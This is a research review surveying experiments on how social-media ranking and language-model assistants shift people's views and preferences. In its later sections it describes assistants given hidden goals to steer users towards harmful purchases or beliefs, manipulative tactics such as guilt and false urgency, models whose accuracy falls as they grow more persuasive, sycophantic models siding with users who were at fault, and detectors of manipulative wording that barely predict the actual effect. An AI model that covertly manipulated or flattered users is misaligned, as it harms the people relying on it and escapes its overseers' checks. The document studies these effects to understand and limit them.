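Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked posts contained more anger and more hostility towards the other side, and made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. How much people use a feed is therefore poor evidence that they want its political content.

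Milli and colleagues then built a feed for each person from the posts they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it had fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Ranking posts by what people say they want could expose people to fewer opposing views. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, so a platform with many more could perhaps find civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome.

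Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared users' basic values with the values expressed in their feeds. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American X users about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

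Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible for the mismatch, since people often reply to posts they disagree with. Under X's 2023 weights, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. On average, Democrats replied to posts slightly at odds with their values, but liked and reposted posts that matched them. The evidence is thin because it comes from 961 reactions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those reactions were replies. X cut the reply weight in August 2026, so if replies were the cause, the mismatch should have shrunk since then, unless X changed other weights to offset the cut.

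Both studies looked at people's feeds at one moment, so neither shows that anyone's preferences changed. They asked people about posts or values rather than about having their preferences changed, so their evidence on endorsement is only indirect. They show that platforms can't treat people's reactions as approval.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the main studies. "Ranked" means the platform's own algorithmic feed.

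| Study | Comparison | Exposure | What it measured | Main result | Definition it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adomavicius and colleagues | Altered predicted ratings | One session | Stated preferences | Ratings moved towards the number shown | Counterfactual, partly autonomy |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological instead of ranked | 3 months | Behaviour and attitudes | Less use, no detectable change in attitudes | Counterfactual |
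| Liu and colleagues | Skewed against balanced videos | 23 minutes on average | Behaviour and attitudes | Different choices, few changes in attitudes | Counterfactual |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | Attitudes, emotions and behaviour | Feelings moved by 2 to 2.5 degrees | Counterfactual |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked against chronological, in both directions | 7 weeks | Behaviour, attitudes and policy priorities | 0.12 standard deviations when switched on, none detected when switched off | Counterfactual |
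| Milli and colleagues | Ranked against chronological posts | One session | Stated wishes and feelings | Ranked political posts less wanted | Endorsement, indirectly |
| Epstein and colleagues | Promoted posts against users' own values | One snapshot | Stated values and behaviour | Correlation of −0.15 | Endorsement, indirectly |

The length of the experiments explains only some of the differences in their results. It could account for the weak effects on the imitation YouTube site, but three months on Facebook and Instagram changed attitudes less than one week of rearranged posts on X. What people saw probably matters more. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one kind of post, chosen because it seemed likely to polarise. Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects can cancel out.

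That would also explain why affective polarisation changed in their experiment but not in Gauthier and colleagues'. In Hardt and colleagues' terms, the effect of rearranging the posts gives a rough lower bound of two degrees on X's performative power over such feelings, at least among people like those in the study.

The chronological feed that researchers use as a baseline also differs between platforms, so switching users to it is not the same treatment everywhere. The switch increased the amount of political content people saw on Facebook and Instagram, but on X it reduced the share of posts that were political from 50% to 47%.

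Other experiments compare using a platform with leaving it. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In a similar experiment in 2020, giving up Facebook seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the researchers' preset threshold for significance. Leaving a platform removes posts from followed accounts as well as the ranking, so these findings fit the idea that those accounts sustain the ranking's effect.

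Finally, the studies cover different periods. The Meta experiment took place during a presidential election, when many people had probably already made up their minds. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment less than a year after Elon Musk bought X, though they cite earlier research that found Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before he bought it. Platforms can also change their software during a study without telling anyone. An effect found on X in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about X in 2026, and even weaker evidence about TikTok.

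### What these experiments leave out

None of these experiments lasted longer than three months, and many of the feared effects would take years to develop. Liu and colleagues struggled to recruit enough people even for sessions of about half an hour, and they think that effects too small for their experiments to detect may never be measurable under controlled conditions. An experiment they cite followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users and got them to watch more balanced news, again without a detectable effect on their attitudes.

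Children are missing from these studies. Piccardi and colleagues and Milli and colleagues accepted only people aged 18 or over, and the average age in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues was about 50. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera explain in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* that studying children's use of recommenders is ethically and practically difficult, which makes simulations attractive. But simulations often assume that preferences stay the same, and children's preferences change as they grow up. These changes would also make it especially hard to isolate a feed's influence on children.

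Most of the evidence is about politics, where adults' views may be unusually stable. The experiments on MovieLens and Netflix did not test whether people's tastes in films changed. Tastes in music, clothes or food might change more easily, because people have less reason to defend them.

Tastes can also take time to form. The researcher Samsun Knight imagines that a recommendation algorithm had controlled how people discovered music in 1978. The algorithm plays early hip-hop to fans of disco and funk, finds that few of them like it at first, and stops playing it. Its prediction is correct, but those listeners might have come to love hip-hop after hearing it several times. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it shows how a system could prevent a change in taste that would otherwise have happened, an effect that short tests would miss.

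None of these studies tested whether a platform gains from changing its users. On X, the ranked feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made users' attitudes more conservative, but this doesn't show that the new attitudes caused the extra engagement, because the ranked posts were also more popular, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect of hostile posts on likes, reposts or time spent, so their results don't support the idea that X profits from hostility, though their sample was too small to rule out a modest gain. To test the incentive, researchers could use different feeds to change people's attitudes, then show everyone the same posts and see whether those whose attitudes had changed engaged more.

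A direct test of endorsement would be much easier to run. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed all participants before and after the seven weeks, so a similar study could add a question to both surveys asking whether people would accept a feed that changed their political priorities. Participants who stayed on the chronological feed would be the unexposed group.

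## Can language models shift preferences when told to persuade?

Researchers can tell a chat assistant what to make people think, which is hard to do with a feed. Most experiments on persuasion by language models do this, so they measure what a model can do when someone gives it a goal, not how assistants affect people in ordinary use. Models with such instructions clearly change people's views. We know less about whether they change what people want, because most of these experiments didn't measure that.

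### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

Participants first rated their view on a numerical scale. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups of similar size. Two groups talked to a model that had a hidden goal. The researchers told one group's model to pursue the goal with particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave the other group's model no instruction to manipulate and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. The control group used no AI and turned over flip cards with short arguments on them. Everyone then rated their view again and had a chance to act on it.

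The task depended on the subject:

- **Public policy:** People rated their support for a proposal, such as ending tax breaks for private schools. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- **Finance:** People divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in their own currency) between a stable fund and a risky one, aiming for the most profit over five years. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their plan.
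- **Health:** People rated which of two food supplements they preferred, one more effective but riskier and the other gentler. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and debriefed everyone at the end. They counted a view as "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint towards the goal, and as "strengthened" if it started neutral or leaning towards the goal and then moved at least half of the remaining distance.

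The study reports its results as odds ratios. Among people whose first investment plan went against the goal, 65% flipped after talking to the model when it was instructed to manipulate (327 flipped and 175 didn't), and 35% flipped after reading the cards (153 flipped and 282 didn't). The odds of flipping were therefore 1.87 with the model and 0.54 with the cards. The odds ratio is 1.87 ÷ 0.54, or about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean the model and the cards worked equally well.

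In each cell, the first figure is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model with only a hidden goal. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| View strengthened | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| View flipped | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
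| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model instructed to manipulate strengthened people's views in 49% of cases in finance, 56% in policy and 59% in health. The flip cards did so in 17%, 47% and 58% of cases, respectively. By this measure, the model did at least as well on health as on the other subjects, and its odds ratio in finance is so large mainly because the cards achieved so little there. King (2026) wrote in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, that the AI was least effective on health, which is true relative to the flip cards.

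Akbulut and colleagues accept that the strong health cards may explain part of the pattern. They presented those cards as reviews from a focus group, which people may have trusted more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, possibly because its safety training made it cautious.

Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to act, even though their views strengthened less often.

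### Conversation against one-sided text

The flip cards were also one-sided, because the researchers chose arguments that favoured one outcome. The comparison therefore shows how much more a conversation shifts preferences than a few one-sided arguments do, but not how manipulation compares with honest advice.

The study did not include a group that talked to an assistant that openly recommended one of the funds and gave sound reasons. Without that group, nobody knows how much of the 30-point gap between the manipulative model and the cards was due to manipulation and how much to having a conversation. If 60% of people in such a group had flipped, 25 points would be due to the conversation and only 5 to manipulation. Google DeepMind has released the materials, so other researchers could add this group.

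In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with language models changed people's political attitudes more than 200-word messages from the same models did. The effect of conversation was 41% larger for GPT-4o and 52% larger for GPT-4.5.

Comparing the two versions of Gemini gives a better idea of what manipulation adds. Across three subjects and four outcomes, they differed significantly in only three of twelve comparisons. All three differences were in people's views rather than their actions, and each time the version told to manipulate had more effect. This still doesn't isolate the effect of manipulative tactics, because both versions had hidden goals and the researchers had told the milder one not to deceive.

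### Hidden goals against neutral advice

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included the neutral adviser that the Google DeepMind study lacked. In the study, 233 people considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that didn't exist or one with hidden subscription fees. People rated all four options from 1 to 10, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

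One version of the assistant gave neutral help. Another had a secret scoring system that awarded it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same scoring system and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the secretly scored assistant, 41.5% when it also had the list of strategies, and 12.8% with the neutral one. For purchases, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative version, well above the rate for the neutral version, which the paper gives as 35.8% in its abstract and 28.3% in its results section.

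This is good evidence that an assistant's hidden goal can affect the advice people take. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the neutral assistant also influenced people, by helping them find the good option. People switched to that option in 31.7% of purchase cases with the neutral assistant, compared with about 5% with the manipulative versions. A control group that rated the options twice without an assistant would show how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from the lack of good advice.

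The list of strategies made little difference to how often people chose badly, but it may have made the assistant's ulterior motive easier to detect. For purchases, 28.9% of people who talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of such a motive, compared with 13.2% for the version without it. Tactics may still matter, because the researchers had told both versions to reason about the person's vulnerabilities, and the version without the list may have come up with similar tactics. With only about 40 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

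*The Hidden Puppet Master* describes a larger experiment, called PUPPET, in which 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Each chose a question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The statement for the investing question was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Some assistants had a harmful hidden goal, some had one meant to benefit the user, and others were neutral.

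A harmful goal doubled the odds that people would move towards the harmful belief. The design also usefully included a benign hidden goal, which separates the effect of the direction of influence from the effect of secrecy. People's ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in either direction, but many of these changes cancelled out, leaving an average net shift of only about 0.15 standard deviations.

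### Why facts persuade, even when they are wrong

The largest experiments are about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured how far people agreed with a statement before and after. They randomly varied the model's instructions. Models told to be as persuasive as they could moved people 8.3 points out of 100 relative to a control group, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. Some well-known psychological techniques, including appeals to the person's own moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

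The instructions that produced more checkable claims also produced more persuasion, about 0.3 points per extra claim. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in the US, Canada and Poland, where AI persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

In the British experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Accuracy also fell when the researchers optimised models for persuasion. They trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12 candidates at each turn. In the open models they tested, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy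 by 2.2 points, even though nobody had rewarded those models for lying.

False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than a source of extra persuasion. One model was no more persuasive when told to fabricate information. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a thoroughly dishonest model could do.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later found that AI persuaded people more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The advantage over the debaters disappeared when they limited the AI to human speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely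 to think their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

If false evidence persuades people as well as true evidence does, their scrutiny isn't filtering out much of what's false. But the AI hasn't necessarily bypassed their reasoning. Someone who changes her mind because of a plausible false statistic that she can't check during a 14-minute chat may be reasoning well from bad information.

### How long the effects last

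In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The same study measured behaviour by letting people donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI than after an unrelated chat, and 7 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could not detect either effect.

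Most of these studies used a single conversation, and none tested repeated persuasion. If each conversation has a small lasting effect, someone who talks to an assistant every day could accumulate a much larger change, or later conversations might add little. Neither Sabour et al. nor PUPPET followed up with participants, so their results could include shifts that faded within hours.

### Beliefs or wants?

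Most of these experiments measured what people thought was true or sensible, not what they valued. The PUPPET ratings are explicitly about beliefs. In Google DeepMind's investment task, participants' goal was to make the most profit, so a changed plan reflects a changed forecast. Even a decision to stake the bonus could follow from that forecast.

Sabour and colleagues call participants' ratings preferences, but participants were judging options for an imaginary user with a fixed budget and fixed needs. A higher rating for an overpriced fitness tracker probably means that the participant thought it suited that user better, so it is little evidence of what the participant personally wants.

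Political attitudes depend on both preferences and beliefs. A voter's support for a high-speed railway depends on how much she cares about travel times and on what she believes the railway will cost. Because much of the persuasion came from factual claims, changed beliefs are the more likely explanation for the shifts in attitude, though the studies didn't test this. The donation results are ambiguous for a similar reason. The researchers told the AI to explain what each donation achieves, so people may have given more because they thought the charity was effective, without caring more about children.

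The supplement ratings come closest to measuring preferences, because which option is better depends on what a person values. One sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning. The other took more than an hour but left people clear-headed.

Even here, a changed rating could reflect a change in beliefs or in priorities. Suppose a woman prefers the gentle tablet before talking to the model and the fast one afterward. She may have come to believe that the fast tablet causes less grogginess than its label suggests, or she may now care less about her mornings. Researchers could distinguish the two by offering her two unfamiliar sleep aids with the same trade-off and fixed, trusted figures for speed and side effects. She would choose the gentler one if only her belief about the tablet had changed, and the faster one if her priorities had changed.

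The experiments did not test whether a persuasive assistant can change what people value. The health results give little reason to expect a large effect. The model with instructions to manipulate flipped 55% of the relevant ratings, compared with 46% for the cards and 41% for the model with only a hidden goal. Willingness to pay for a trial supply was between 10% and 11% in all three groups. But these were short conversations about products people had never heard of, so the results don't rule out larger effects on tastes that develop over months.

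### Does manipulative wording predict the effect?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers would like to judge an assistant by its replies alone. To test whether this works, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal.

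These rates are approximate because the automatic judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a harder set. With simulated users instead of people, the two rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%, so a developer who tested only on simulated users would have seen more than twice as many manipulative replies as real people received. An assistant that simply helped simulated users decide used cues in 1.9% of replies.

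The model instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues in about three and a half times as many replies as the version without those instructions, but their results in the policy experiments were almost the same. It flipped 49% of opposing views, compared with 46% for the other version, and about 15% of people in each group donated. Given the sample sizes, the true difference in flipped views could be as large as ten percentage points, but it is clearly not proportional to the difference in cue use.

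Individual cues gave mixed results. People were less likely to change their views or act when the model appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their views when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These correlations are weak evidence because the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests they ran and had to revise them after finding an error in their data. The resistance may also have come first and prompted the model to appeal to fear. Researchers would have to add or remove a cue at random to learn its effect.

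*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports a similar gap. It scored all 1,035 conversations for manipulation, deception and persuasiveness, using methods from four earlier projects. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the assistant was, had a correlation of 0.14. The correlations may be low partly because the study counted any movement in belief, including movement away from the assistant's goal and ordinary inconsistency in how people used the scale. Even a perfect detector of manipulation would correlate only weakly with that measure.

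The researchers then asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. The predicted shifts had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones, but the best model's predictions were still wrong by 14.3 points on average. Always predicting no change would have been only slightly worse, with an average error of 15.7 points, because that is how far people's ratings moved on average.

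Counting cues is still a good way to find process harm, such as a guilt trip that fails. But a developer can't treat a low count as evidence that an assistant has little effect. In the policy experiments, the Gemini model given only a hidden goal used few cues and still changed many people's minds.

The number of factual claims predicts persuasion far better, at least when researchers compare averages for groups of conversations. In the 2026 study, it accounted for 89% of the variation between 13 such groups. But it would not work as a test for manipulation, because a good teacher also makes many factual claims. The features that best predict a conversation's effect are not the ones that make it manipulative, so developers need to measure both the assistant's wording and its effect on readers.

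## Do language models shift preferences in ordinary use?

Most people use a language model for writing, advice or conversation, and usually nobody has told it to change their minds. Researchers have studied this kind of use by giving assistants a slant or a personality and measuring the effect on users, or by searching real conversations for warning signs. The experiments show that people's views can shift without their noticing. The best evidence of a changed preference is that people who spend weeks with a friendly model come to want more AI company than people who spend weeks with a cold one.

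### Slanted writing suggestions

A writing assistant can influence people who never asked for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

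*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the results of two more experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others ran later, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote alone, one got suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and one read a list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who got suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone probably don't explain the whole shift.

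The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions. The experiments don't show what causes the shift. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, or the suggestions may bring one side's arguments to mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people writing with an AI assistant search their memories less for ideas and spend more effort evaluating the ideas on the screen, which fits the second explanation.

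In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their views weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Views again moved towards the slant of the suggestions, while the control group's did not. Most people who saw slanted suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. Warning some people about the slant before they wrote, and telling others straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift.

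Disclosure worked much better in Smith and colleagues' experiment, which labelled manipulative replies during the conversation. Timing may matter, and Williams-Ceci's team also wonders whether warnings need to appear beside the suggestions. Disclosure tests can therefore miss both hidden influence and open pressure.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But the experimenters chose the slant, so the results show what a slanted assistant can do, not how slanted the suggestions in ordinary email programs are. They are good evidence that people's views changed, at least in the short term, but not that their preferences did, since political attitudes also depend on beliefs.

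### Advice that takes the user's side

Assistants often side with their users without being told to. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these people to be at fault, but on average the models told 51% of them that they were not.

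The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. They instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The approving version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for an ordinary assistant. On seven-point scales, its users rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

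The comparison is weak because the other version criticised people, so the gap combines the effects of approval and criticism. On average, people rated their own rightness at about 5.2 with the approving version and 4.2 with the critical one. If a neutral adviser would have left them at 5.0, approval raised the rating by only 0.2 points.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral assistant. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so both results could hold. But this result makes it more likely that criticism caused part of the earlier gap.

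The experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows a difference in how people viewed a conflict and what they intended to do about it, but not that they valued the relationship less. A man who decides he was right has less reason to apologise, even if he cares about his friend as much as ever.

### Wanting to go back to the assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while a fourth group had none. Each week, the people with an assistant rated how inclined they were to ask it for advice and to ask friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one.

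People who used the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. They were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

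This is evidence of what people want from an assistant, but not necessarily that their preferences changed. Each group in the three-week experiment rated its own assistant. If people already wanted to feel understood, they would be more inclined to return to an assistant that made them feel that way, without any change in their preferences. To test for a change, the researchers could have offered every group the same new assistant at the end and compared how much each group wanted to use it.

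Assistants increasingly adapt to what they know about a user, which could make people more attached to them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. For 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships. One version of the assistant received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile from a survey, and a third had no personal information. The table separates changes over the five days from the effects of personalisation.

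| Outcome | Change over the five days | Difference with personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the assistant | Up 0.15 points per session | None detected |
| Perceived usefulness | Up 0.14 points per session | None detected |
| Reported uptake of its advice | Up 0.08 points per session | Lower at first in both groups, but the survey group caught up |
| Personal details shared | Up 0.16 per session | Rose faster with memory |
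| Comfort with asking human experts for advice | Down, except in the survey group | 0.30 points higher with the survey profile |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | Up 0.17 points overall | Lower in both groups |

Personalisation therefore had less effect than one might expect, and some of its effects made people less receptive to the assistant. For example, the memory group reported lower uptake of advice on the first day, when the assistant had no personal information to use, so the instructions about how to personalise probably caused this.

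The changes over time are harder to interpret because every group used an assistant. People may have answered differently because they had become used to the questions. The analysis covers only people who finished, and about a tenth of those who started did not. If people who disliked the assistant were more likely to leave, the average would look better than it should. The fall in comfort with asking human experts may be an early sign of a changed preference, but researchers would need a group without an assistant to establish that.

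### Liking less and wanting more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring a change in what people want. It distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the desire to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less.

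Researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, that varied in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, from cold and formal to intensely warm. They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

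On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same weeks, people became sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with warmer versions. At the end, people with warm versions scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5), after adjusting for their answers beforehand. In a separate trial in which 1,506 people had only one conversation, the model's warmth made no detectable difference a month later.

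This is better evidence of a changed preference than the sycophancy experiment, because everyone rated the same thing, AI companionship in general, before and after. It is still not conclusive, because the 5.8 points are the difference between warm and cold versions, and part of that could come from cold versions putting people off. A changed belief could also explain the difference. People with warm versions saw the assistant more as a friend than a tool, and became more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. Someone who comes to think that an assistant enjoys their company may want to talk to it more, even if they value company no more than before.

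Across all versions, 23% of people came to like the assistant less and want it more, a worrying combination. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern. Four weeks with a warm version had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The effects on attachment and future wants were strongest at moderate warmth. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the unsteered model to that level of warmth, so the result is relevant to ordinary products.

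To apply the endorsement definition, researchers would need to ask people before such a trial whether they would be willing to start wanting an assistant they enjoyed less. Few would probably agree.

### Sponsored answers

Companies are experimenting with advertising in chat assistants, which gives them a reason to influence what users buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. They picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better or worse on average than the rest. Some participants used a search engine, and others used one of five leading language models.

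Afterwards, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. In the table, accuracy is the share of books named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

| How people encountered sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them | Change in share keeping the book after the reveal |
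|---|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| First in a chat assistant's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Assistant with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Assistant with instructions to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

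The chat assistant that only listed sponsored books first did not lead people to choose them significantly more often than the search engine did. The large effects appeared only when the assistant was instructed to persuade, so they show what an advertiser could achieve rather than what an assistant does by default. The labels helped people identify sponsored books but did not significantly reduce how often they chose one.

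The $1 offer tested whether people valued the books that the assistant had promoted. Between 30% and 39% kept their book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models produced real conviction rather than superficial compliance. That goes further than the result supports, because about two-thirds of people in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. Most people evidently cared little about their choice, which would have made it easy to influence.

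The experiment therefore shows that people's choices changed, but not that their tastes did. After the reveal, roughly one in seven people in the three persuasion groups who had kept a book switched to the money, so some rejected the influence once they knew about it.

Users may be able to counter sponsored recommendations by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that this short request defeats such recommendations in twelve language models. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception, a problem that users' own precautions don't solve.

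### Warning signs in real conversations

None of these experiments measures how often such problems occur when people use an assistant for their own purposes. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They searched for three kinds of distortion, which roughly correspond to beliefs, preferences and choices. For each kind, they estimated how often a conversation had a severe potential to distort and how often it contained signs that distortion had happened.

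| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the assistant for moral judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | The user leaves many personal decisions to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

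These rates are low, but in a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have a severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues had language models read the conversations. A small model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, and a larger one rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each kind of distortion. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Rare errors also matter when the problem itself is rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000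 as "severe", those errors alone would produce a "severe" rate of 0.05%. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

Some individual patterns are still troubling. People sent partners or relatives messages the assistant had drafted, then returned to say the words hadn't felt like their own. Others adopted conspiracy theories the assistant had endorsed, then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them expressed no regret.

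Researchers can't tell from the logs how much of this the assistant caused, because there is no comparison group. In the typical case of distorted belief, the user brought the idea and asked for confirmation, the assistant agreed, and the user built on its answer. Someone convinced that his neighbours are spying on him might have found the same agreement in an online forum. Experiments with sycophantic assistants make a causal effect plausible, but what would have happened to these users without the assistant is still unknown.

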